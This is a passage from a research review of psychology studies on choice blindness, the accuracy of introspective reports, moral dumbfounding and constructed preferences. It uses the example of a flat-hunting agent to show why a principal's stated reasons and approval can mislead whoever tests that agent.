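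*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by changing how much people trusted the experimenter. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card", so they could report a swap with one click and no awkward conversation. They still reported only about one swap in five.

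Halfway through, some students saw a fake Windows error message and went for help. An actor posing as a researcher fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

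The effect appeared again, and was again brief, when an actor in a waiting room praised or criticised the laboratory to 41 students, and when 442 people online read different welcome messages. In both experiments, people who expected incompetence also clicked the button slightly more often when there had been no swap. Doubt therefore seems to have made people more willing to report a mismatch, but not necessarily better at seeing one. Marchant and colleagues suggest that participants assume by default that experimenters do not make mistakes.

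The strongest evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. The Tübingen team showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and asked which was more beautiful. In 8 of 30 rounds, the team replaced the chosen photograph with the other one, showed it for five seconds, and then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the team explained the trick and showed them every pair, and participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. On average, each participant wrongly identified less than one pair as swapped.

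Ten of the 41 had said nothing about the swaps during the experiment. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. One of the ten was audibly surprised by the first two swaps but justified the pictures anyway. People who justify a picture they know is wrong are playing along, so these explanations were not sincere and don't count as confabulation.

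When the team repeated the experiment on 23 people with greyscale photographs of women's faces, participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time. But they later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked out about two other pairs each. Combining the two experiments, the team estimates that people had silently noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps. That estimate depends heavily on the experiment with colour photographs, and the evidence is much weaker for faces like those in the 2005 experiment.

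Pupils widen when a person is surprised, so the team also measured participants' pupils while they looked at the picture, before they spoke. Pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary choice, whether or not the participant reported the swap. In the face experiment, they widened even for swaps that participants neither reported nor picked out later. The team takes this as a sign that people had noticed. In 2023, Pärnamets and colleagues found a similar widening for unreported swaps but thought it might reflect extra mental effort by people who were unaware of the change. Pupil size cannot easily settle this disagreement, so the team's argument depends more on the memory test.

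It is unclear how far this explains the 2005 results. The Tübingen team acknowledges that its findings may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand, where people have no computer error or mistaken keypress to blame. Before explaining anything, the team asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the photograph experiment, and 30 of the 41 described the swaps. When Johansson and colleagues asked a similar question, they found only one detection they had not already counted. This large difference suggests that most of the people in Lund really had missed the swaps.

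The two teams also differed in how they counted remarks that clearly described the original picture after a swap. The Tübingen team counted them as reports of the swap, while the Lund team treated them as truthful explanations from participants who had not noticed it. Either interpretation could be right, but the Tübingen one would make detection look more common.

### Weak preferences and poor memory

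If the two options are almost equally good, a person has little reason to object to getting the other one. Some of the Tübingen participants said this, and one described the choice as "a 50:50 decision." In both of that team's experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been more confident in their choice. In the supermarket, shoppers who detected a jam swap had seen a bigger difference in quality between the two jams, though this was not true of tea.

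Johansson argues in his thesis that because participants chose between only two options, researchers could be certain that they had wanted the one they didn't receive. That is correct, but their preferences may have been weak. Shoppers who missed a swap had found the samples easy to tell apart, rating the ease at 7 or 8 out of 10, but people can tell two samples apart without caring which one they get. However, shoppers also rated their confidence in their choices at 8 out of 10, which suggests that they were not indifferent. Weak preferences probably explain some missed swaps, but not all.

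People may also miss swaps because they forget what the face they chose looked like. They can still remember preferring the face on the left, so the intention need not have vanished in two seconds, which Johansson and colleagues thought would be odd. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* supports this explanation for unfamiliar faces, which people remember badly. Participants neither reported nor later picked out 26% of swaps between greyscale faces, compared with 7% of swaps between colour photographs.

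Memory seems less important in the pension experiment, where a short test of what participants recalled did not predict who would detect a change. McLaughlin and Somerville admit that the test was imperfect. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when researchers first interviewed people in detail about how they had made their choice. The interview may have helped people remember their choice or made them pay more attention to what came next.

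A warning may not be enough to prevent choice blindness. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, studied people who had picked out a suspect as eyewitnesses and were then misinformed about whom they had picked. Warning them that errors could occur helped them detect the mistake faster but did not increase the number who detected it.

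### How well the effect replicates

Several teams have found that people miss swaps, but the rates vary. Before the card experiment, the Lund researchers ran three versions on a computer, with 18 to 22 people in each. Total detection rates were 19% for abstract patterns, 32% for women's faces and 37% for men's. UCF Pressbooks describes a repeat of the face experiment with participants of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese descent, which had similar results. Marchant and colleagues cite no meta-analysis in their 2025 review of the field, so the studies are best compared side by side.

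| Study | What people chose between | Noticed at the time | Noticed then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues (2005) | Printed faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jams | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Teas | 14% | 32% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | Close to the total | 28.5% to 37.2% |
| Marchant and colleagues, first experiment | Faces on a screen | About 20% | Not measured |
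| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Greyscale faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

The high figures at the bottom of the table come from experiments with eight swaps per person, and people reported more of them as the experiment went on. The Lund researchers saw a similar effect with three swaps, since anyone who caught one began to watch for others. When they discarded everything after a person's first detection, the detection rate fell. The first swap therefore probably best shows how often unsuspecting people notice. In the Tübingen photograph experiment, 24% of participants reported the first swap at the time, much closer to the figures in other studies, but 76% later remembered it.

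### Missed swaps and real preferences

Hall and colleagues concluded that if people will accept the reverse of their decision as what they wanted, the outcome of a choice cannot simply reveal an underlying preference. This is a fair warning against treating acceptance as proof of preference, but people may still have had a preference to begin with. They made the original choice with both options in front of them, and the trick came only afterwards. Many people who did not notice a change to their pension described the fund they had originally picked, which they could not have done if the choice had left no trace.

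A participant who picked the smiling woman, missed the swap and then justified choosing the solemn one may still have been right about whom she found more attractive. The experiment casts doubt on her later explanation and on her ability to check what she was given.

Suppose the woman looking for a flat picks one of two that her agent shows her, and the agent books a viewing of the other by mistake. She may look at the confirmation, see a flat with large windows and say she chose it for the light. She may believe this, or she may suspect an error and assume she clicked on the wrong listing. Either way, a tester who relied on her approval and her reasons would wrongly conclude that the agent had done what she wanted. The tester could find the mistake by comparing the booking with a record of her original choice.

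She would be more likely to catch the mistake if she felt strongly about the flat, had taken her time over the decision or had already seen the agent get something wrong. If she misses it, the error may also affect what she says next. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports that accepting a swapped option can change later preferences. Researchers have since tried the same trick on people who compare AI answers, whose choices help to train and test the models.

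## What people report accurately and what they leave out

The choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not how often people are right about the choices they did make. To find out, researchers need evidence of what influenced someone that doesn't depend on their own account, and a single choice provides almost none. Morris and colleagues therefore had each person make 100 choices before explaining them.

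### Measuring what mattered to each person

The researchers ran three studies of this kind, each with 300 people recruited online and matched to the US population by age, race and gender. In two of the studies, people chose between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each home on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the details changed from one pair to the next. In the third study, people chose between real films that viewers had rated on nine attributes, such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. Afterwards, they had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

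Morris and colleagues then worked out from each person's choices how much each attribute had counted. The textbook method of choosing is to give every attribute a weight and add up the weighted scores:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1, with negative weights for things the person dislikes, such as traffic. Someone who chooses this way will usually pick the home with the higher value, more reliably when the difference is large. The researchers looked for the weights that best explained all 100 choices.

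Many people simplify the task, so the researchers also allowed for three shortcuts:

- Decide on one attribute alone, such as size.
- Treat every attribute that matters as equally important.
- Note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much.

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods including the full weighing. Only 40% of participants used the full weighing. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which could make an accurate report look wrong. To test their procedure, Morris and colleagues ran it on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they already knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

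After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. They had not known these questions were coming.

### How accurate the reports were

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine weights the person reported with the nine weights inferred from the choices. They later showed some participants' choices to paid observers, who tried to work out the same weights.

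| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for paid observers | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

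A correlation can be high even if someone exaggerates every weight, so the researchers also measured how far apart the two sets of weights were. On the scale from −1 to 1, reported weights were off by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Such a person needs only to name that attribute to get a perfect correlation, and most could. This raises the average for homes, but people who used several attributes were also accurate, as the table shows. People's accuracy also didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored. For just the three attributes each person had weighted most heavily, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

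People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% picked the right method, well above the one in six expected from guessing, but most people still got some part of it wrong. A principal may therefore know that size and commute both matter to her without knowing whether she trades one off against the other or counts the points in a flat's favour. An agent would need to know this to decide how many extra minutes of travel a second bedroom is worth.

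These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the outcome. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The experts were much more accurate about the share of people who would describe their method correctly, predicting 36%.

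### Paid observers

Participants might have reached their answers by thinking about what people generally want in a home, or by noticing what they had picked. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparing people with outside observers for this reason, and Morris and colleagues used a demanding version of that comparison. Each observer went through all 100 choices made by one participant, then answered the same questions about that person. Observers could earn a bonus for accuracy, but participants could not.

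Participants still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to describe the method correctly. The observers' 0.63 for homes is fairly high, so someone who sees enough of a person's choices can learn a lot about them without asking. But a tester who never asked would have missed some of what the participants knew.

The advantage participants had over observers may not come from introspection. Participants could have remembered choosing a real home, or held theories about themselves, such as "I would hate to live somewhere small". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and race. Neither finding rules out a private theory,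 since two people of the same age and background can have different ideas about themselves. For a tester, the accuracy of the knowledge matters more than its origin, though the origin would matter if the theory were out of date.

### How far the result extends

The studies made accurate reporting easier in some ways. The table named all nine attributes and the questionnaire listed them again, so people didn't have to work out what might have influenced them, as the shoppers in the stocking study did. Morris and colleagues also randomised the order of the attributes and which home appeared on which side. This is good practice, but it means the accuracy figures cover only influences that look like reasons, not the kind that Nisbett and Wilson found people omitting. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this directly by adding subtle visual cues that are known to affect such choices and asking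 people what changed.

The researchers also told all participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, so the studies cannot show how accurate people would have been without that instruction. They excluded 16% to 22% of each sample, partly for inattention and partly for incoherent answers about which features they preferred. A principal who is distracted or confused by the questions may report less accurately than the participants who remained.

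Some errors could have the opposite effect and make accurate reports look inaccurate. Morris and colleagues assumed that each person used the same weights and method throughout, which would be wrong for anyone who changed their mind halfway. They therefore regard their figures as a lower limit. That is reasonable for errors of this kind, but treating the figures as a lower limit does not correct for the effects of the listed attributes, the instruction or the exclusions.

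People may also weigh attributes differently when comparing options in a table than when choosing in real life. A woman who rates "quiet street" highly when comparing flats in a table may forget about it while standing in a sunny living room. Her report could accurately describe her choices in the experiment but poorly predict which flat she would rent.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be measurement error, because there were only nine attributes per person. None of the measures the researchers tried predicted accuracy reliably, including tests of attention and reasoning, experience with the kind of choice, and questionnaires on how much insight people felt they had into themselves. A tester therefore cannot identify the accurate principals by asking them how well they know themselves.

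### Reporting a thought and explaining it

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that people can report what they have paid attention to. This information stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. Some of it then passes into long-term memory, where a good question may help people retrieve it. If they never paid attention to something, they have nothing to retrieve, and they will infer an answer if they have to give one.

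Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report multiplying 45 by 7, getting 315 and keeping that number in mind, but not how they knew that 3 and 4 make 7, because that answer simply came to mind. Practice makes more steps automatic, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

Ericsson and Simon separated thinking aloud from explaining because explaining can change what people do next. Someone who thinks aloud says what is already on their mind, while someone who explains has to look for connections they may not have considered. In a 1962 experiment, Gagné and Smith required some people to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Those people solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did better on a harder one afterwards. In other experiments, people who merely thought aloud mostly worked more slowly but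 reached similar answers.

Reports made during a task often agree closely with behaviour. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people sorted illustrated cards into piles and stated the rule they were following. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where their stated rule required. Guessing can explain an earlier experiment in which people seemed to know more than they could say, placing about 72% of the cards correctly but giving a correct rule only 48% of the time. There were only two piles, so someone who did not know the rule would still be right half the time. People could therefore get 72% right by knowing the answer on only about 44% of trials, close to the 48% on which they gave a correct rule.

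Ericsson and Simon thought that many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants had been asked questions they could not answer from memory. Some were asked why they had accepted more electric shock than average, but they would have had no reason to compare themselves with other participants at the time, so they had no comparison to remember. People who read the passage about the drowned baby had to judge how they would have reacted without the description of the crib, an experience they never had. In other studies, the question came too late or led people to give a general summary instead of a memory.

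A re-reading of Maier's two-cord experiment found that people who said the solution had come to them all at once did not mention the hint, a swinging cord, while everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did. Perhaps some people attended to the hint long enough to remember it, while others went straight from the hint to the solution and forgot it. This would explain the omissions without assuming that nobody can report what helped them.

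Ericsson and Simon's defence of self-reports is less useful to a tester than it first appears. A tester who asks the woman what would have changed her choice is asking about something that did not happen, much like the question about the missing crib. She may accurately report thinking "only ten minutes by train", but she cannot tell from that memory whether she would have saved the flat if the journey had taken forty minutes.

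Morris and colleagues asked people for a general summary after 100 choices. The answers were often accurate, although Ericsson and Simon would expect such summaries to be unreliable. Ericsson and Simon made one exception, for people who follow the same procedure every time and so may be aware of the procedure itself and recall it without going back over individual choices. Someone who always picked the biggest home could do this easily. Recalling a fixed procedure may also explain some of the accuracy among people who used several attributes, but nobody has tested this.

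If a tester asks, "Did the commute matter to you?", the woman can say yes without remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon consider it better evidence when someone mentions a consideration unprompted while describing what they were thinking. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that such a record is reliable "only for what it positively contains". Noise may therefore matter to the woman even though she didn't mention it.

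### What people forget by the time anyone asks

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared reports made during a task with reports made straight after it. Twenty-four students added three-digit numbers in their heads, solved anagrams, chose between gambles and completed visual patterns. Depending on the task, a student worked silently, thought aloud, or worked silently and then reported what they had been thinking.

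Students who reported their thinking afterward, with only their answer in front of them, made 25% to 74% fewer statements than students who thought aloud. On addition problems and gambles, they left out early steps more than final ones. For addition, they made 82% fewer statements about early steps and 30% fewer about final steps. For gambles, they made 52% fewer statements about early steps and no fewer about final steps.

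Other students could see the original problem while they reported. On addition problems, these students gave an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from those who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspected that some of the steps were reconstructions, since anyone looking at a sum can work out how to do it. They could not prove this, because thinking aloud may itself leave out steps, and they had no perfect record to compare the reports with.

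Thinking aloud also affected performance more than Ericsson and Simon had predicted. It raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers. Students may have taken more care over the gambles because someone was listening, and speaking may have made it harder to remember partial sums. These explanations are guesses, and each combination of task and reporting method had only six students. Russo and colleagues recommended checking every time whether people who think aloud perform differently from people who work silently.

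If the woman explains her shortlist in the evening, she may remember that she liked a flat but not that she first ruled out everything without a lift. If she talks while she browses, she will mention the lift, but she may choose more carefully than she would have alone. An agent can easily record these comments. The tester would still have to check them against choices she makes in silence to find out whether they describe how she behaves when nobody is listening.

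### Influences that escape attention

If people can report only what they attended to, they might be able to report more by attending to more. Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, develops this idea in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025). The title refers to a well-known experiment in which people concentrating on one part of a scene failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it, though the gorilla was easy to see for anyone who looked. Morris proposes that people miss some of the mental events behind a choice in the same way, because their attention is on the choice. He calls this *internal inattentional blindness*, and thinks people could become aware of these events by attending to them.

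The hypothesis concerns larger mental steps, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Morris does not expect anyone to observe how their brain computes depth from two eyes, or the details of how a memory comes back. He leaves open whether people miss the larger steps entirely, forget them at once, or notice them without seeing their significance.

Therapists and meditation teachers provide much of the support for the idea that people can learn to notice thoughts they used to miss. Their clients often say they have done so. Morris thinks these reports are a reason to test the idea but not good evidence for it, since the clients may only have learned a new theory about themselves. The experimental evidence is limited. In one line of research, people became able to predict their results on a timed test of their gut reactions to social groups after psychologists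 told them to attend to those reactions.

The interview study mentioned earlier, in which people caught far more swapped photographs after detailed questioning, was a response to Nisbett and Wilson (Petitmengin et al., 2013). An interviewer helped the participant return to the moment of choosing and describe it. Petitmengin and colleagues warn that people trying to describe an experience tend to slip into justifying it or stating general beliefs, and part of the interviewer's job is to bring them back.

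However, a participant could notice that the faces had been swapped and still be wrong about what attracted her to the one she had chosen, so the study is only weak evidence that the interview made people's reasons more accurate.

*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (Hurlburt, 1990) points out that Nisbett and Wilson made an exception for people whom a researcher interrupts during a process, tells to pay attention and coaches in introspection. Hurlburt's own method does all of these things. A beeper sounds at unexpected moments, and a trained participant describes what they were experiencing just then. Describing a single second can take half an hour. Hurlburt thinks these reports can be accurate partly because he never asks participants why they had an experience, what brought it on or whether it was typical.

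His caution suits the study of experience, but a tester needs some of the answers he avoids asking for. A principal also doesn't have time to spend half an hour on each flat.

Morris expects that just telling people to attend to their thoughts will not usually be enough. Mental events are brief, and people have to watch them while doing something else. People may also turn away from what they discover, especially if it is unflattering. If he is right, the instruction that he and his colleagues gave to everyone in the homes and films studies may have had little effect, and their accuracy figures would apply more widely. If it had a large effect, the figures would apply mainly to principals who have prepared to watch themselves. Comparing people who receive the instruction with people who don't would help settle this.

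Morris proposes a stricter test of his hypothesis. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. The effect disappears if all the repetitions of one item come in a row, which few people would guess from common sense. If people trained to attend to their thoughts reported an influence of familiarity when it existed and none when it did not, their accuracy would be unlikely to come from a better theory about themselves. Observers given the same training should not improve as much.

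### Rules people apply but do not state

English speakers say "a big red bus" and would notice at once if someone said "a red big bus", but few can state the rule about the order of adjectives. People may apply moral rules in the same way. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested whether people could state three principles that their judgements appeared to follow:

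- Harm caused by doing something is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect.
- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without contact.

Participants judged pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. When they judged the two stories differently, the researchers asked them to justify the difference. As in the method used by Morris and colleagues, the researchers had independent evidence of what affected the judgments before they looked at the explanations.

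People could generally explain their moral judgements by citing physical contact or the difference between acting and failing to act, but they generally could not cite the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect. For example, someone might think it worse to divert a runaway trolley so that a man's body stops it than to divert it onto a track where a man happens to be standing. Asked why, they might say that the two cases feel different, or mention something that was the same in both.

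A correct explanation does not prove that the person had the principle in mind while judging. They could have found the difference afterwards by comparing the two stories, as an observer would. Failing to explain does not prove that the principle played no part either, because the distinction between a means and a side effect is hard to put into words. The experiment does show that people's accounts can be good guides to one criterion and poor guides to another, even when the same people answer the same kind of question.

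Some people who recognised that physical contact had affected them were reluctant to defend it as morally relevant. The woman looking for a flat might similarly realise that she had been avoiding streets with boarded-up shops. She might then ask the agent to ignore the shops, or say that she had been right to avoid those streets. Her account of what had influenced her would be accurate either way, but the agent could not tell from it whether she wanted the shops to count.

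In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, working with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, described a more extreme failure to give reasons. They interviewed students about acts that seemed offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students said this was wrong, citing the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story had ruled these out, many abandoned their reasons but kept their judgement, and some admitted that they could not explain it. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*. Haidt took it as a sign that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

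Critics think the students had reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship, and that a happy outcome does not make the risk acceptable. A person who drives home drunk without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. On this view, a student who mentions emotional damage has given a good reason, and drops it only because the interviewer insists that nothing bad happened.

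In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman tested a similar objection. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if the interviewer wants a further one. Once the researchers excluded both groups, almost nobody was left who condemned the act without a reason.

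Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers does not show that it was the person's own reason. They asked people to explain their judgement before showing them any suggestions, and checked whether people applied the same reason to other cases. Few people stated the concern about harm, endorsed it and applied it consistently. Under this stricter standard, some people again appeared dumbfounded.

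Royzman and colleagues' standard risks crediting people with reasons they only recognised when prompted, while McHugh and colleagues' standard risks denying reasons to people who are inarticulate or inconsistent, as most people sometimes are. The interviews also tested how well students could defend a view against a determined opponent, which is a different skill from knowing why they held it.

The dispute matters for any questionnaire that offers people a list of reasons. The participants who chose homes also rated a list, but Morris and colleagues could compare their ratings with 100 choices. If the woman rejects a flat and then ticks "unsafe area" on a tester's list of possible objections, the tester cannot conclude from the tick alone that safety was why she rejected it. The tester would learn more by asking for her reasons before showing her the list, then checking whether she also rejects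 other flats in areas she considers unsafe.

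## Preferences formed or changed by being asked

If the woman rejected a flat because the street was noisy, a tick beside "unsafe area" misreports her reason. But if the tester asks how much extra rent she would pay each month to cut ten minutes from her journey to work, she may never have thought about it and so have no figure to recall. She will probably name one anyway. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering instead of recalling it from memory.

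### Questions with no stored answer

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in 1964, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. Only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Their answers differed no more over four years than over two, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made them drift further apart. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions while the rest answered more or less at random. He came to call the random answers *non-attitudes*.

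In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. A person with a steady view may be unsure what "leave it to private business" covers and so give different answers on different days. When Achen corrected for this kind of error, people's opinions looked much more stable. The disagreement is hard to settle from the interviews alone, because a vague question and an absent opinion both produce inconsistent answers.

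Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions, described two extreme positions in his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" On one, people have a value ready for any sensible question, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. On the other, they have settled values only on familiar matters and must work out the rest on the spot from a few basic values. Fischhoff thought that people are more likely to have a ready answer when they know the subject, have lived with the consequences, have heard others discuss it and do not have to trade very different things against each other. The woman probably meets these conditions when she says she wants a quiet bedroom, but she does not meet them when she has to put a monthly price on ten minutes.

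When people do construct an answer, irrelevant details can affect it. Schilbach (2020), in the MIT lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, describes an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. Business students looked at products such as wine and computer accessories. They said whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others. For a cordless keyboard, the average offer rose from $16.09 among the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to $55.64 among the fifth with the highest.

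In the other experiment, people listened to 30 seconds of unpleasant noise and were asked whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for a certain sum. Then they stated the least they would accept to listen for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 39.8 cents on average, and those asked about 50 cents wanted 59.6. Everyone had already heard the noise, so nobody needed the sum as a hint about how bad it was. Both groups wanted more money for longer noise, in similar proportions. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. People did not know what the noise was worth to them, but they knew they should be paid more for a longer burst.

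Later researchers who repeated the noise experiment found a weaker effect, and Schilbach thinks such effects are likely to matter less where people have experience. Even so, if an agent asks the woman whether she would pay $200 more for a shorter commute before asking how much she would pay, the $200 may raise the amount she gives. Her later answers about longer and shorter journeys may all be consistent with that amount, and the tester could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

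### Two bets and two rankings

The form of a question can also reverse a preference. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, first showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet offers an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4.
- The long shot offers a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40.

On average the safe bet pays $3.56 (8/9 × $4) and the long shot $4.44 (1/9 × $40). When Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered this pair in a 1990 study, 71% of participants chose the safe bet. But when participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% priced the long shot higher. At least 38% must therefore have chosen the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

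Suppose one of these people chooses the safe bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $8. If the prices show what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. A trader could exploit her by selling her the long shot for $8, letting her swap it for the safe bet, which she says she prefers, and buying the safe bet back for $3.50. She would be $4.50 poorer and own neither bet.

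The usual explanation is that people answer the two questions by different methods. Someone naming a price gives a lot of weight to the sum on offer, here $40, because a price is also a sum of money. Someone choosing between the bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. Under this explanation, the two answers can conflict without either being a misreport. Slovic drew on such results in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) to argue that people often form a preference while answering, by a method that depends on the question.

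The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments. In 1979 they ran their own with real money and tighter controls, and the effect persisted. But when Chu and Chu traded with participants in the way described above in 1990, most of them stopped contradicting themselves after a few losses. They may have learned from the losses what they had preferred all along, or they may have settled on a preference because having none was losing them money.

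A tester who asks the woman to choose between two flats, and then asks what rent she would pay for each, could get two different rankings in the same way. Neither would obviously be her real preference.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether asking people why they like something changes how much they like it. They had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had judged to range from very good to very bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote down why they had chosen their main subject at university. Then everyone rated the jams.

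The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. The choices of those who analysed their reasons, and of those who rated every feature of every course, agreed less with expert opinion than the other students' choices did.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation extends Nisbett and Wilson's. A student who has to say something about a jam may mention the lumps because they are easy to describe, though they had little to do with why she liked it. She then adjusts her opinion to match what she wrote.

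In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks question this reading of the jam study. Students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they had given, so they knew the immediate basis of their judgement, even though the experts had a different one. The students may also have tried to look consistent. Most of them gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have relied on memory and on whatever was easiest to describe. Five people in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

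The objection that students wanted to look consistent is the weakest of these. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report that the researchers threw away the written reasons, and that a second experimenter, who did not know which students had written them, then collected the ratings anonymously. Students could still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves, but that would be one way that giving reasons changes a preference, so it would not count against the result.

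A more basic difficulty is that disagreeing with an expert about jam is not a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore had people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. After the students rated the posters, the experimenter told each student she could take a poster home and left the room while she chose.

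Among students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. The students who gave reasons found it easier to praise the humorous posters, giving about twice as many reasons for liking them as for disliking them. Their reasons for liking and disliking the paintings were about equal in number. When an assistant scored how much liking each student's reasons expressed, the score correlated 0.93 with the student's own ratings.

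An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what price they would want for it. Students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. They had liked their poster as much as the others did when they took it, so the disappointment came later. Wilson and colleagues think that the written reasons faded and the students went back to judging posters as they usually did.

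One part of the result does not fit that explanation well. Students who analysed their reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than those who took a painting without analysing their reasons, although on this explanation they had nothing to regret. There were only 14 students in the first group, so the difference may be chance. The effect also seemed to occur mainly among students who had taken few art courses, as one would expect if settled tastes are harder to change, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

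Newell and Shanks report no direct replication of the jam study. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine got a similar result with basketball fans, who predicted the winners of games less well after analysing their reasons. Some researchers had made the related claim that people choose better if a puzzle distracts them while they decide, but in an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option however they made the decision.

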